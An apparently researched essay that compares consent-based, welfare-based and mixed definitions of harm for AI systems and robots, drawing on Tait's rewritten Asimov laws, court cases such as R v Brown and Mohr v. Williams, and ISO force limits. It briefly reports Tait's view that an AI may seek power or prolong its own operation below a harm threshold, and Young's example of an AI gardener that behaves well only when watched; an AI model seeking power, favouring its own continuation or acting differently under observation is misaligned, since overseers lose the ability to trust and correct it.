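| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Under Treatment 1, 20 per cent of patients die. Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them, so Treatment 1 counts as harming 16 per cent of patients. Treatment 2 counts as harming the full 20 per cent because it causes every death that follows it, even when the disease would have killed the patient anyway.

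Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so no treatment would be better than Treatment 2. This doesn't always follow, because Richens and colleagues also count the benefits. Their rule gives Treatment 2 a score of 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment a score of 0.5, so Treatment 2 is better whenever λ is below 3. But at the λ of 100 used in the drug calculation, no treatment scores higher and the objection holds.

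An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, revised after Halpern's death in February 2026 and under review that year, relates the two definitions to a dispute among statisticians about personalised medicine. Dawid and Senn hold that a doctor should treat whenever the average effect is positive, and Sarvet and Stensrud broadly agree. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients who would die if treated but recover if untreated. Beckers and colleagues show that their proposal is a simple case of Richens and colleagues' rule, so the objections Beckers and colleagues raise to that rule's choice of default also apply to it.

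### Four cases

The permission and welfare accounts ask different questions, and the answers can combine in four ways.

| | The person is worse off | The person is not worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **Consented** | Surgery that fails. Bare definition: no harm. Welfare account: harm. | Surgery that works. Both: no harm. |
| **Did not consent** | A secret assault that leaves an injury. Both: harm. | A stranger's undetected nap in your bed. Bare definition: harm. Welfare account: no harm. |

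Ruth's case, the failed surgery, favours the welfare account. The nap favours neither account as clearly. While you are at work, a stranger lets himself in, sleeps on your bed for an hour, straightens the covers and leaves. You never find out, and you lose nothing. A welfare theorist would say, as with the borrowed bicycle, that he wronged you but did not harm you, which seems at least as natural as saying that he harmed you.

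The assault is harder for the welfare account to explain if the attacker leaves no injury. Suppose he molests a sedated patient, who never learns of it and feels no effects. A classical utilitarian has to say this did not harm her, because it made no difference to her experience. Many people will find that unacceptable, even if told that he wronged her gravely. A preference utilitarian can say it did harm her, since she did not want anyone to do this to her. But you presumably don't want strangers in your bed either, so on this view the stranger's nap there would harm you too.

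Feinberg's approach gives a better answer. He held that an event can set back a person's interests even if she never experiences it, and even after her death. A person also has a far greater interest in who touches her body than in who lies on her bed, so the assault can be a serious harm and the nap a trivial one or none at all. The bare definition counts both as harms but gives no basis for ranking the assault as worse.

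### Can consent cancel every harm?

English courts have refused to let consent excuse every injury. *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), usually called *R v Brown*, concerned a group of men who had injured willing partners during sado-masochistic sex in private. According to the law report in The Independent, nobody suffered permanent injury, needed medical attention or complained, and the police found out by chance. The House of Lords upheld the convictions by three votes to two.

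Lord Templeman, who was in the majority, accepted that consent is a defence to common assault that causes no actual bodily harm. For more serious injuries, he held that consent is a defence only if they are inflicted in the course of a lawful activity. His list included surgery, ritual circumcision, tattooing, ear-piercing and violent sports such as boxing. He declined to add sado-masochism, which he considered cruel, degrading and unpredictably dangerous.

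The court took "bodily harm" to mean a hurt or injury that interferes with health or comfort and is more than "transient and trifling", and then asked whether consent could excuse it. It therefore counted the injuries as harm despite the consent, which fits the welfare account's use of the word. The decision is weaker evidence about what consent should permit. Lord Templeman doubted that some of the victims had genuinely consented, because of their youth and the use of drink and drugs, and it is hard to see how a concern for welfare alone could allow boxing but forbid these encounters.

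Lawyers still dispute the case. Ayesha (2026), in *Does the judicial restriction of consent under section 47*, notes that the offence of causing actual bodily harm requires an underlying assault or battery. If consent can make the touching lawful, it is unclear what the more serious offence would be based on.

John Stuart Mill's argument about slavery is more awkward for the permission view, because Mill usually thought adults should be free to take their own risks. In *On Liberty* (1859), he allowed the state to require a warning label on poison, but objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale. Yet he denied that a person may sell himself into slavery. Mill argued that the reason for leaving a person's choices alone is his freedom, and that by selling himself he would give up all his later freedom.

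A defender of the bare definition can reach Mill's conclusion without mentioning welfare, by holding that people may always withdraw consent. If the slave objects ten years later, his earlier agreement no longer covers what his owner does to him. But this doesn't help when an act cannot be undone. Suppose a man agrees to take a drug that will permanently destroy his ability to make choices. He will never be able to withdraw his consent, so the definition implies that the drug doesn't harm him. It seems more plausible that he has agreed to a terrible harm.

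The philosopher Patrick Lin concluded in *Would 'Deviant' Sex Robots Violate Asimov's Law of Robotics?* (October 2018) that a robot that hurts people who ask for it does not harm them in the sense that matters for Asimov's First Law. He reasoned that the user's pleasure presumably outweighs the pain, and that the robot does not wrong someone who requested it. Ryan Calo, a law professor, took a similar view in *Would a BDSM Sex Robot Violate Asimov's First Law of Robotics?*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He compared the robot to a boxer, who does not commit battery by hitting an opponent who has agreed to fight. He also warned that a robot forbidden to cause any pain could not drag an injured person out of a burning building.

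Lin's two reasons usually go together, but they need not. Suppose a man asks the robot to break his finger because he thinks he deserves to suffer. He gets no pleasure from it, and the finger never heals properly. Under the bare definition, the robot does not harm him if his consent is valid, but under a welfare account it does. A defender of the bare definition may reply that someone who makes this request is too unwell to consent, but that reply may rest on a judgment about his welfare.

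### Choosing the lesser harm

Some of this disagreement is about words. Two people can agree that Ruth consented, that she can no longer walk unaided and that her surgeon behaved properly, and still disagree about whether to call the result a harm. They could drop the word and talk about setbacks and unpermitted changes. Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with less problematic notions. Replacing the word is harder in law. The draft of the European Union's AI Act that Beckers and colleagues examined referred to "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

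Giving up the word would not settle what a machine should do when every option is bad. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car on the motorway and will hit it in eight seconds, but the driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car can steer into the safety fence, which will injure Bob, or carry on and injure both drivers much more severely. There is no time to ask anyone. Under the bare definition, both choices harm Bob, and the definition doesn't make steering into the fence the lesser harm.

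Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. These utilities favour the fence over the other car. But if those are the only two options and the default is that Bob is unhurt, their formula for the size of a harm scores both at 0.5. Hitting the fence scores 0.5 because the test of causation can hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the other car, and Bob would then have been unhurt. Hitting the other car scores 0.5 because the best alternative would have left him at 0.5 instead of 0. Their 2022 definition has an extra condition for "strict" harm that breaks the tie by excluding cases where the alternative would have been worse, but *Quantifying Harm* sets this condition aside because it rarely matters.

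A defender of the permission view could let Bob choose in advance, perhaps when he buys the car. That is a sensible policy, but Bob will need a measure of welfare to judge how bad each injury would be, and nobody has asked the other driver for permission.

Alternatively, the defender could add a measure of the amount of harm to the bare definition. Counting unconsented changes would make a forced haircut worse than a single stab wound, since the haircut alters thousands of hairs. Measuring the physical size of the changes would make repainting a house without consent worse than cutting a nerve. Critch's infiltration is a numerical measure, but it falls to zero when a victim knows exactly what is about to happen. The most promising measure is how strongly the person would object, but this ranks outcomes by her preferences, so it is already close to a preference-based welfare account.

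A machine can also go wrong by relying on amounts of welfare. Beckers and colleagues discuss Billy, a healthy man walking past a hospital where five patients will die without organ transplants. Maximising total welfare seems to favour killing him for his organs. They avoid this by setting the default as everyone continuing in their current state of health. Killing Billy then harms him, while sparing him harms nobody. But this works only if the five patients' default already includes their approaching deaths. If the default is that they stay alive, the definition implies that sparing Billy harms five people, and adding up the harms again favours killing him. The permission view forbids the operation without choosing a default, because Billy has not agreed to it.

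## Mixed definitions written for AI systems

A designer who wants to rank harms and still account for consent can use a mixed definition, which measures damage and lifts the prohibition on causing it when there is valid consent.

Tait's preprint, posted in November 2025 without peer review, gives a mixed definition in full mathematical form. Tait blames the failures of Asimov's laws on vague wording rather than the ideas behind them, and rewrites all three. Under the new First Law, an AI must choose an option that keeps the expected physical and psychological damage to each identifiable person below a threshold, "absent informed, revocable, and competence-verified consent". If no option does this, the AI must minimise total expected damage "in lexicographic order", applying one test first and using the next only to break ties. The Second Law requires the AI to carry out people's requests,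 and the Third requires it to prolong its own operation, but the First overrides both.

### How the revised First Law works

The consent set, *C*, is a list of pairs. The pair (*a*, *h*) is on the list if person *h* has validly consented to action *a*. Doing nothing counts as an action. The expected damage that action *a* does to person *h* is:

> d(a, h) = E[ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) r(t) dt ]

Here r(*t*) is the rate at which the action damages the person at time *t*. The factor e^(−λt) gives less weight to later damage, the integral adds up the damage until a cut-off time *T*, and E averages over everything the AI thinks might happen. The threshold, *X*, applies to each person separately, so the AI can't use a low average damage per person to justify serious damage to Ruth.

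Suppose *X* is 10, *T* is 20 years and λ is 0.1 per year. An injury that would count as 20 today counts as about 8 if it happens nine years from now, so the AI may cause it without consent. An injury 21 years from now counts as nothing. A 1 per cent chance of an immediate injury of 500 counts as 5, which is also below the threshold. An act that does 9 units of damage is allowed each time, even if the AI repeats it daily, unless the whole series counts as one action.

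Tait includes the threshold to deal with the problem of annoyance, and the cut-off to stop the AI from spending its whole existence modelling remote consequences. Tait leaves it to the legal authorities in each place to set *X* and *T*, and regards the resulting variation as an advantage. The same robot might need Ruth's consent for an act in one country but not in another.

The law sorts actions into three sets:

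- F_C contains every action to which at least one person has consented.
- F_U contains every action for which each person has either consented or faces damage below *X*.
- F_P, which Tait calls the "paradox set", contains every action that does damage of *X* or more to each person.

The AI then chooses in this order:

1. If F_C contains anything, it selects any action from F_C.
2. If F_C is empty but F_U is not, it selects the action in F_U with the lowest total damage.
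3. If F_U is empty, it selects the action in F_P that does the least damage to the worst-affected person, and uses total damage to break ties.

### One person's consent or everyone's?

Suppose the threshold is still 10 and there is mould in the kitchen that Ruth shares with her brother, who has asthma. The robot can spray the mould with a strong fungicide, scrub it with soap or leave it alone. Ruth has agreed to the spray but her brother has not, and nobody has asked either of them about the other two options.

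| Action | Damage to Ruth | Damage to her brother | Total | Who has consented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 2 | 40 | 42 | Ruth |
| Scrub | 1 | 3 | 4 | Nobody |
| Do nothing | 4 | 6 | 10 | Nobody |

Tait's formula for F_C requires only one person's consent. Spraying is therefore the only action in F_C, so the robot has to spray, although this does four times the threshold damage to a man who never agreed to it. If F_C required everyone's consent, it would be empty. The robot would move on to F_U, which contains scrubbing and doing nothing, and it would scrub.

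The one-person version conflicts with the law's wording, which most naturally means that each person's consent lifts the limit only for that person. It also undermines one of Tait's examples. Tait says the separate limit for each person would prevent a medical robot from killing a patient, Billy, to harvest his organs. But if one of the five patients waiting for those organs knew about the plan and consented to it, killing Billy would be in F_C, and the robot could select it. The formula doesn't require the person who consents to be someone the action would damage.

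Requiring everyone's consent avoids these results, but hardly any action has the consent of every identifiable human, so F_C would nearly always be empty and the AI would use F_U instead. That is an improvement, because F_U already matches what the law seems to mean, which is that each person either consents or stays below the threshold. In the one-person version, the exception for consent in F_U never has any effect, because the AI uses F_U only when F_C is empty, and F_C is empty only when nobody has consented to anything.

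The first step would still be a problem if everyone consented, because the robot may select any action in F_C without comparing the damage. Suppose Ruth and her brother both agree to the spray and to the scrubbing. The First Law allows either, even though spraying does more than ten times as much damage. Under Tait's combined policy for all three laws, when nobody has made a request, the robot chooses the consented action that best prolongs its own operation, so it would spray if scrubbing wore out its arm.

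The underlying mistake is to treat permission as a reason to act. Ruth might consent to a blood test in case her doctor ever wants one. If nobody has consented to anything else or asked the robot for anything, the robot has to take her blood, even though it could also choose to do nothing.

Deleting the first step would solve most of this. The robot would start from F_U, so it would never need Ruth's consent for her brother or her brother's consent for Ruth, and it would choose scrubbing over spraying even if they had both agreed to either method. The combined policy puts permissible requests first, so the robot also wouldn't refuse every tattoo on the ground that leaving the skin alone does less damage. However, the wording and the formula rank those requests differently. The authority of the person asking comes first in both, but the second criterion is efficiency in the wording and the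 time of the request in the formula.

### When every option is bad

Tait imagines two cars sinking into a river when the AI can rescue the people in only one of them. Somebody suffers damage above the threshold whatever the AI does, so F_U is empty if nobody has consented. The third step then applies to F_P, which contains only actions that seriously damage everyone. Rescuing one car spares the people in it, so that action isn't in F_P. Doing nothing is, so the formula requires the AI to let both cars sink. If there is an unharmed bystander on the bank, doing nothing isn't in F_P either, and the formula selects no action.

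The result is just as bad for Bob's self-driving car. Only carrying on seriously injures both drivers, so it is the only option in F_P, and the car carries on.

Tait clearly did not intend this, and an easy fix is to let the third step choose from all feasible actions. Bob's car then steers into the fence, which injures only Bob. At the river, the worst-affected person drowns no matter which car the AI rescues, so the AI breaks the tie by total damage and rescues the car with more people in it.

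The repair leaves a moral choice open. The law refers to total damage, while the formula is based first on the damage to the worst-affected person. If the AI must do either 100 units of damage to one person or 99 units to each of a thousand people, the formula ranks the second option as better. Tait allows local law to settle the exact order.

### Consent only matters above the threshold

The revised First Law allows some damage if the person consents to it, but it never forbids an act just because the person didn't consent. A robot may therefore secretly put a safe antidepressant in Ruth's tea, or let a stranger into your bed while you are out, because neither act does any damage.

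The undetected assault on a sedated patient is a more serious problem, because it may cause no physical or psychological damage. Lowering the threshold does not help, because zero damage is below any positive threshold. A legal authority could count the violation itself as damage, but this would make the lack of consent part of the damage and bring the mixed definition closer to the bare one.

Tait defends this permissiveness in another context. Tait would allow an AI to seek power, prolong its own life or disobey a command from someone with little authority, as long as it doesn't raise expected harm to people above the threshold. Tait argues that alignment is meant to make systems safe rather than obedient. But someone who objects to what a robot is doing in her home may care about more than her safety.

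Above the threshold, the law has the opposite problem, because it sets no limit on how much damage consent can excuse, whereas the House of Lords set one in *R v Brown*. The law's requirement that consent be "revocable" might rule out the drug that destroys a man's ability to choose, since he could never change his mind afterwards, but that strict reading would also rule out amputations. If he only needs to be able to withdraw consent before the act, the drug is allowed.

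### Courts, verbs and options

A designer could also leave the definition of harm to the courts. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that AI systems should respect negative human rights, such as the rights to life and property, which protect people from interference. A behaviour complies with these rights, on the paper's definition, if a particular system of adjudication would judge that it does. Few cases would reach an actual court. The AI would learn to predict the verdict from sources such as case law, statutes and human feedback, and would discard any plan too likely to violate a right.

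Some risk has to be tolerable, because almost every action carries a little. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest a penalty that depends on the most reward the system could ever earn from its main task, R_max, and on *p*, the probability of a violation at which a plan should stop being worthwhile:

> penalty = R_max / p

If R_max is 100 and *p* is one in a thousand, the penalty is 100,000. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of violating the right then has an expected penalty of 100, which cancels the largest possible reward. The method only works if the reward has a ceiling. If a system is told to maximise the number of its owner's happy descendants, the reward has no obvious ceiling, so a large enough family could outweigh any penalty. The penalties also reflect severity, so killing someone carries a larger penalty than cutting off her little finger.

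Their definition doesn't mention consent, but courts consider it when they decide whether a touch was an assault or a visit was a trespass. A system that predicted English courts well would learn that consent excuses a boxer's punch but not the injuries in *R v Brown*. Courts also weigh most human rights against one another (the right not to be tortured is a rare exception), so another person's right could outweigh someone's refusal.

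This approach is closer to how societies handle consent than Tait's rule is, and it doesn't require anyone to write out every exception. But the AI would also learn the courts' mistakes. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that past decisions reflect the biases of their time, and want later decisions to be able to overrule obsolete ones. They also note that past human rights cases mostly have people, governments and companies as defendants. A court is unlikely to have considered whether a robot may read Ruth's mood from her face and choose its words accordingly. When the sources conflict, the system is supposed to ask a human or refrain from acting.

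Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, start from particular kinds of harm, named by verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". They call these thick harm verbs because each one both describes what physically happens and evaluates it. An analyst, with help from a language model, works out which objects, properties, mechanisms and circumstances a machine has to track to recognise each harm. For "crush", a robot closing a drawer would presumably have to track a person's fingers, the width of the gap and the force of its own arm.

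Consent could be one of the circumstances, but its role would vary by verb. A needle punctures Ruth's skin whether or not she agreed to the injection, so the machine needs to check for consent separately. "Steal" already implies that the owner did not agree. "Kill" applies with or without consent, and English law does not accept the victim's consent as a defence to murder. These differences suggest that Tait's single consent clause is too simple, and that a machine may need different rules for different harms.

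*The Non-Harm Invariant* (2025), a self-published essay, stays closer to the bare definition but replaces change with a loss of options. It defines harm as "the non-consensual collapse of another agent's option-space". This makes a forced haircut much less serious than imprisonment, but its protection covers only agents that can weigh possible futures and own their preferences, which might exclude a newborn.

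### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that every definition of harm given to a machine must leave something out. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, treats the truth about harm as a random variable, *O*, and the machine's specification of harm as another, *S*. The entropy H(*O*) measures how uncertain one is about *O* before consulting the specification. Mut(*O*; *S*) is mutual information, as in Critch's formula: here, the amount of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that whenever harm is ambiguous or depends on context, so that H(*O*) is above zero:

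> Mut(O; S) < H(O)

Young derives this from the premise that harm is external to the machine and from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem which implies that processing data cannot add information about its source. Young concludes that no amount of data and no learning algorithm can close the gap.

The data processing inequality doesn't show that information must be lost. Mutual information equals H(*O*) minus the uncertainty about *O* that remains once the specification is known, so Young's inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains. If someone tosses a coin and writes down the result, the coin is external to the notebook, but the notebook still records all of the coin's one bit of entropy. To rule this out for harm, "external" has to mean that no specification could settle what is harmful. Young supports this with work on meaning by the philosophers Hilary Putnam,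 Saul Kripke and W. V. O. Quine. If their arguments are right about harm, the inequality follows immediately, but nearly all the support for it then comes from the philosophy.

Young also points out that medicine has not fully specified harm after millennia of effort. This is good evidence that the task is hard, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

Entropy can also come from variety among acts rather than ambiguity about them. If half of a robot's possible acts are harmful, H(*O*) is one bit even if everyone agrees about every act. A rule that classified every act correctly would provide the whole bit of information, while one that misclassified one in ten harmful acts and one in ten harmless ones would provide about 0.53 bits. Young's conclusion depends on uncertainty that remains when all the facts are known, such as the dispute over whether the undetected nap harms you. Young suggests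 estimating the entropy of harm from how often people disagree about ethical cases, although some of that disagreement will come from careless answers.

Young proposes the ratio Mut(*O*; *S*)/H(*O*) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. A rule that was wrong about every act would get a perfect score of 1, because reversing its answers would give the right ones. The ratio also ignores how severe the mistakes are, so it is a poor guide to safety without a separate measure of severity.

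*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses the more useful question of how much information about the true reward a specified reward must contain for a system that pursues it to be safe. It proves a lower bound and gives conditions under which the amount needed is prohibitive. However, the proof assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that a broken leg is bad would reveal nothing about a broken arm. Human values have far more structure, which should make them easier to specify. The result also concerns systems that pursue a reward, so it does not apply directly to a rule that only forbids certain acts.

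If Young's argument works against definitions based on consent, it works equally well against those based on "damage", "welfare" or "worse off". Consent has a small advantage, because the rule can direct the robot to ask Ruth whether she wants her kitchen rearranged, so nobody has to specify that in advance. It may still be unclear whether her answer is valid, what it covers and whose surroundings the kitchen belongs to. A mixed definition has to deal with those questions and also with what counts as damage, although it can ignore consent when the damage is small.

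A system can also act safely without a complete definition. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language, and the system considers several interpretations of the description so that it can decide cautiously. A guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by at least a set amount compared with giving no prediction. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An increase from 1 to 2 per cent raises them by about 0.70, while an increase from 50 to 51 per cent raises them by only 0.04, so the guardrail is much more sensitive to the first. The designers could include consent by describing the event as an injury to someone who had not agreed to the risk, but the interpretations would then have to cover "agreed" as well as "injury".

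Even a complete definition would not guarantee good behaviour. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, imagines two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. One has learned the wrong idea of beauty and openly plants imported tulips in hexagons. The other understands what its owner wants but prefers grass, which is easier to maintain, and plants native flowers only when someone is watching. A better definition might help the first gardener but would do little for the second, which already knows what its owner wants.

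Young's own remedy is to build limits on speed, force and reach into the hardware. These limits would work whatever the software does, even if the robot misunderstood harm or ignored it, but they cannot take consent into account. A robot too weak to break the finger of the man who asked it to would also be too weak to give Ruth chest compressions, even if she had agreed to them in advance.

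## The body: touching, treating and altering a person

The bare definition is closest to existing law where it concerns the body, because courts have long treated unpermitted touching as a wrong even when it does no damage. In England, a person commits a battery by intentionally or recklessly applying unlawful force to someone else, and even the slightest touch counts as force. In *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions*, Mrs Justice Steyn (2023) quoted the leading explanation, which Lord Justice Robert Goff gave in 1984. He started from the principle that "every person's body is inviolate" and concluded that the law protects people from any physical molestation, as well as from injury. Consent generally makes the contact lawful.

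Battery requires contact, whereas the bare definition of harm requires a change. A stranger who strokes Ruth's hair on a bus commits battery even if her hair ends up as it was. A robot that turns off her heating until she shivers changes her body without touching her.

English criminal law also considers what the person who did the touching believed. Someone who honestly but wrongly thinks the other person consents is not guilty of battery, however unreasonable the belief. Under the bare definition, only actual consent matters, which seems better for someone designing a robot. If mistakes about consent were excused, a robot that was bad at recognising refusals would hardly ever break the rule.

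### Skilful surgery without permission

In *Mohr v. Williams*, a 1905 Minnesota case, a patient had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time and found it in worse condition than the right. Her family doctor, who was there at her request, looked at the ear and agreed. The surgeon then operated on the left ear instead, removing part of the eardrum and scraping away diseased bone. She sued him for assault and battery, claiming that he had greatly impaired her hearing.

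The court accepted that the operation was skilful and generally beneficial, but held that it was still a battery if the patient had not consented and there was no emergency, even though the surgeon meant well and wasn't negligent. Her agreement allowed him to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Her family doctor's failure to object did not establish her consent. She had asked him to come because she was nervous about the anaesthetic, and nothing showed that she had authorised him to approve a different operation.

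The benefit did affect the amount of compensation. The jury had awarded $14,322.50, which the trial judge considered excessive, and the higher court upheld his order for a new trial. Any damages would depend on the extent of her injury, taking into account the disease, the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith.

The court therefore used permission to decide whether the surgeon had acted wrongly, and something like a welfare account to decide how much he owed. The bare definition provides only the first test. Like the example of the secret antidepressant, *Mohr* supports a rule of conduct more clearly than a definition of harm, because the court considered the injury separately from the wrong.

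Unlike the patient in *Mohr*, who never had a chance to refuse the operation on her left ear, Mary Schloendorff said that she had refused surgery. She entered a New York hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. Her doctors found a lump, and she agreed to an examination under ether. By her account, she told a doctor that there must be no operation, and repeated this to the night nurse and to the doctor who gave her the gas. A surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost several fingers. The surgeon and others contradicted her, but the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital, so the appeal judges had to assume that she was telling the truth.

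In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the New York Court of Appeals, held that mentally competent adults have the right to decide what others do to their bodies, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency. Schloendorff lost because she had sued the hospital, and the court held that the surgeons were independent professionals, not the hospital's servants, so any liability was theirs.

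Taken together, the cases fit the bare definition, which does not count silence as consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement even if she never said no.

### Contact that needs no permission

If every touch required consent, nobody could board a crowded train. Goff dealt with this in *Collins v Wilcock*. According to the summary in LawTeacher's *Collins v Wilcock* (2021), a police officer wanted to question a woman she suspected of soliciting. When the woman walked away, the officer grabbed her arm, and the woman scratched the officer. The officer had no power to detain her, so the grab was a battery and the court quashed the woman's conviction for assaulting the officer.

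Goff explained that the law makes an exception for physical contact that is generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life. His examples included jostling in a supermarket or on the underground, a friendly handshake at a party, and a tap on the shoulder to get someone's attention. Gripping the shoulder to hold someone back falls outside the exception. Repeated tapping may also fall outside it if the person being tapped is plainly ignoring the taps. Goff accepted, though, that someone lost or distressed could tap a second time, and possibly more.

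Goff noted that people used to explain these contacts as implied consent, but that it had become more common to treat them as a general exception. The bare definition can stay as it is if everyone who boards a train has consented to some jostling, but if the law permits jostling without consent, then an ordinary, lawful contact counts as a harm under the definition. The second explanation seems more accurate, since a passenger who announced that nobody may touch her would presumably still have no grounds for complaint if someone bumped into her when the train lurched. A defender could say that jostling is a harm the law tolerates, but then a robot that must never harm anyone could not share a crowded lift.

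The appeal before Steyn concerned the limits of the exception. A man was worried because his partner was drunk and walking along a busy road. He grabbed her by the shoulders and took her towards his car, although he knew she didn't want to go. When he let go, she fell. His lawyer argued that she had given implied consent, and relied on an earlier case in which a police officer had lawfully taken a drunken woman's arm on some steep garden steps. Steyn pointed out that the officer had not acted against the woman's will. She upheld the conviction and rejected the idea that, because the man thought he was acting in his partner's best interests, he could use implied consent to override a refusal he knew about.

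These cases give a designer some features to use: the purpose of the touch, how much force it involves, whether it restrains the person, and whether she has objected. A care robot could steady Ruth on the steps if she had not objected, but could not drag her indoors for her own good. However, Goff's final test was whether the contact went beyond generally acceptable standards, which he said depends on the facts of each case. A machine could try to learn those standards from examples, much as Bajgar and Horenovsky want it to learn how courts decide.

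But most of the examples would show people touching people, and there is little settled custom about touch by robots. Ruth may not mind if her brother squeezes past her in the kitchen, but she may well mind if a heavy machine does. A robot also needs the exception less than a commuter who can't avoid other passengers, because it can usually wait for Ruth to move and can say her name instead of tapping her shoulder. The safest version of the exception would therefore cover only contact that the robot can't reasonably avoid or that Ruth has shown she doesn't mind.

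### Breath, ethanol and traces of toxin

Many changes to the body involve no touching. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked how much of a toxin a person can feed someone before violating her boundary, and whether the carbon dioxide in a person's breath, a little ethanol or a lot of ethanol would be acceptable. Read literally, the definition counts each of these as a harm if the person affected has not consented. It would include the carbon dioxide Ruth inhales when her brother breathes out in the kitchen, even though the change to her blood is too small to notice.

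The definition therefore needs a threshold below which a change does not count as harm. Physical size is a poor measure, because a glass of water alters the contents of Ruth's stomach far more than a lethal trace of botulinum toxin does. The threshold has to depend on what the substance does to her, so anyone who sets it has to decide which effects matter. This brings back part of the welfare account that the bare definition was meant to avoid.

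People also differ in how sensitive they are. A spoonful of wine in a sauce has no noticeable effect on most diners, but it may sicken someone who takes disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence that causes an unpleasant reaction to alcohol. A trace of peanut that is harmless to most people can kill someone with a severe allergy. A threshold set for the average person would leave the most sensitive people unprotected, but one set for the most sensitive would prevent a robot from cooking ordinary meals for anybody else.

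Small doses can also build up. Suppose the threshold for some substance is 1 unit, the robot gives Ruth 0.9 units a day, and her body clears half of what it contains each day. Each dose is below the threshold, but the amount in her body just after a dose approaches:

> 0.9 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 1.8 units

The robot should therefore apply the threshold to the total in her body, including what she has absorbed from other sources, if it can estimate that.

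Some people object to a trace for reasons unrelated to its physical effects. A Muslim may refuse food cooked with wine, and a vegetarian may refuse a capsule made of gelatine. A threshold based only on effects would let the robot ignore these objections. The threshold would work better as a default that each person can lower by refusing, just as a tap on the shoulder may stop being acceptable once the person objects. This right to refuse needs some limit, because Ruth can't require her brother to stop breathing in their kitchen, though she can reasonably refuse wine in her dinner.

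### Limits on force and pressure

Engineers who build robots to work beside people instead limit how hard a robot may press or hit someone, whether or not she has agreed to the contact. The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people without a fence between them. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2021) explains that the specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard and does not allow it to go beyond the onset of pain or cause even slight injuries.

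DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the values that ISO adopted, some of which are listed below. A newton (N) is roughly the weight of 100 grams, so 140 N is about the weight of 14 kilograms. The last column shows twice the clamping force, which the guidance allows when the person is free to move away.

| Place on the body | Pressure when clamped (N/cm²) | Force when clamped (N) | Force in a free impact (N) |
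|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 110 | 130 | No value |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 65 | No value |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Shoulder muscle of the upper arm | 190 | 150 | 300 |
| Back of the dominant hand | 200 | 140 | 280 |
| Pad of the dominant forefinger | 300 | 140 | 280 |

The robot has to meet both the pressure limit and the force limit. The pressure limit matters most for edges and corners, which concentrate a small force on a small area. Padded surfaces may not hurt the skin but can still damage deeper tissue or knock someone over, so the force limit matters most for them.

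The pressure limits come from a study of pain in 100 people, described in DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). A machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against a fixed part of the body, steadily increasing the load, and the person pushed a button when it began to hurt. The researchers set the limit for each part of the body at the third quartile of the results. If they used the term in its usual sense, about three-quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below the limit. As with ethanol, one number has to cover different bodies, although pain is much easier to test.

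The force limits have a weaker basis. They come from a review of 180 publications, and the guidance describes them as thresholds for injuries below the lowest grade on a standard severity scale. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, report that nobody had checked these limits in experiments on people. Researchers at Fraunhofer IFF, a German institute, have since tested over 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device, and have proposed replacement limits for all 29 places on the body that the specification covers.

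ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the revised industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Its annex on limits for clamping and free impact is non-binding guidance. The standard assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes healthcare, household products and places open to the public, so it does not cover Ruth's robot. A designer could still use its limits, but an elderly woman with thin skin may bruise under a load that a factory worker would barely notice.

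### Ruth refuses the injection

Suppose Ruth understands what the injection is for, knows that it would help her, and refuses it. Under the bare definition, the robot would harm her by giving it anyway. A court following *Mohr* would probably hold a human nurse liable for doing the same, though it would call the act a battery and might award only small damages if Ruth got better. The nurse could not rely on implied consent, for the reason Steyn gave.

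A limit on force would not protect Ruth. If the robot pushes the needle in with 1 N, it uses less than 1 per cent of the 150 N limit for the upper arm. The pressure limit of 190 N/cm² does forbid the injection, whether or not Ruth consents, because 1 N spread over the full width of a needle half a millimetre across produces about 510 N/cm². If the drug came as a nasal spray, the robot could probably give it against her will without exceeding either limit. Most of the change to her body comes from the drug, which a force sensor can't detect.

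The permission test suits the deliberate act, because Ruth should decide whether a drug enters her body. Limits on force are better for accidents. If she steps behind the robot while its arm is swinging round, it has no time to ask her permission, and a rule based on consent doesn't specify how much force is too much. A sensor can stop the arm within a fraction of a second without information about what she wants.

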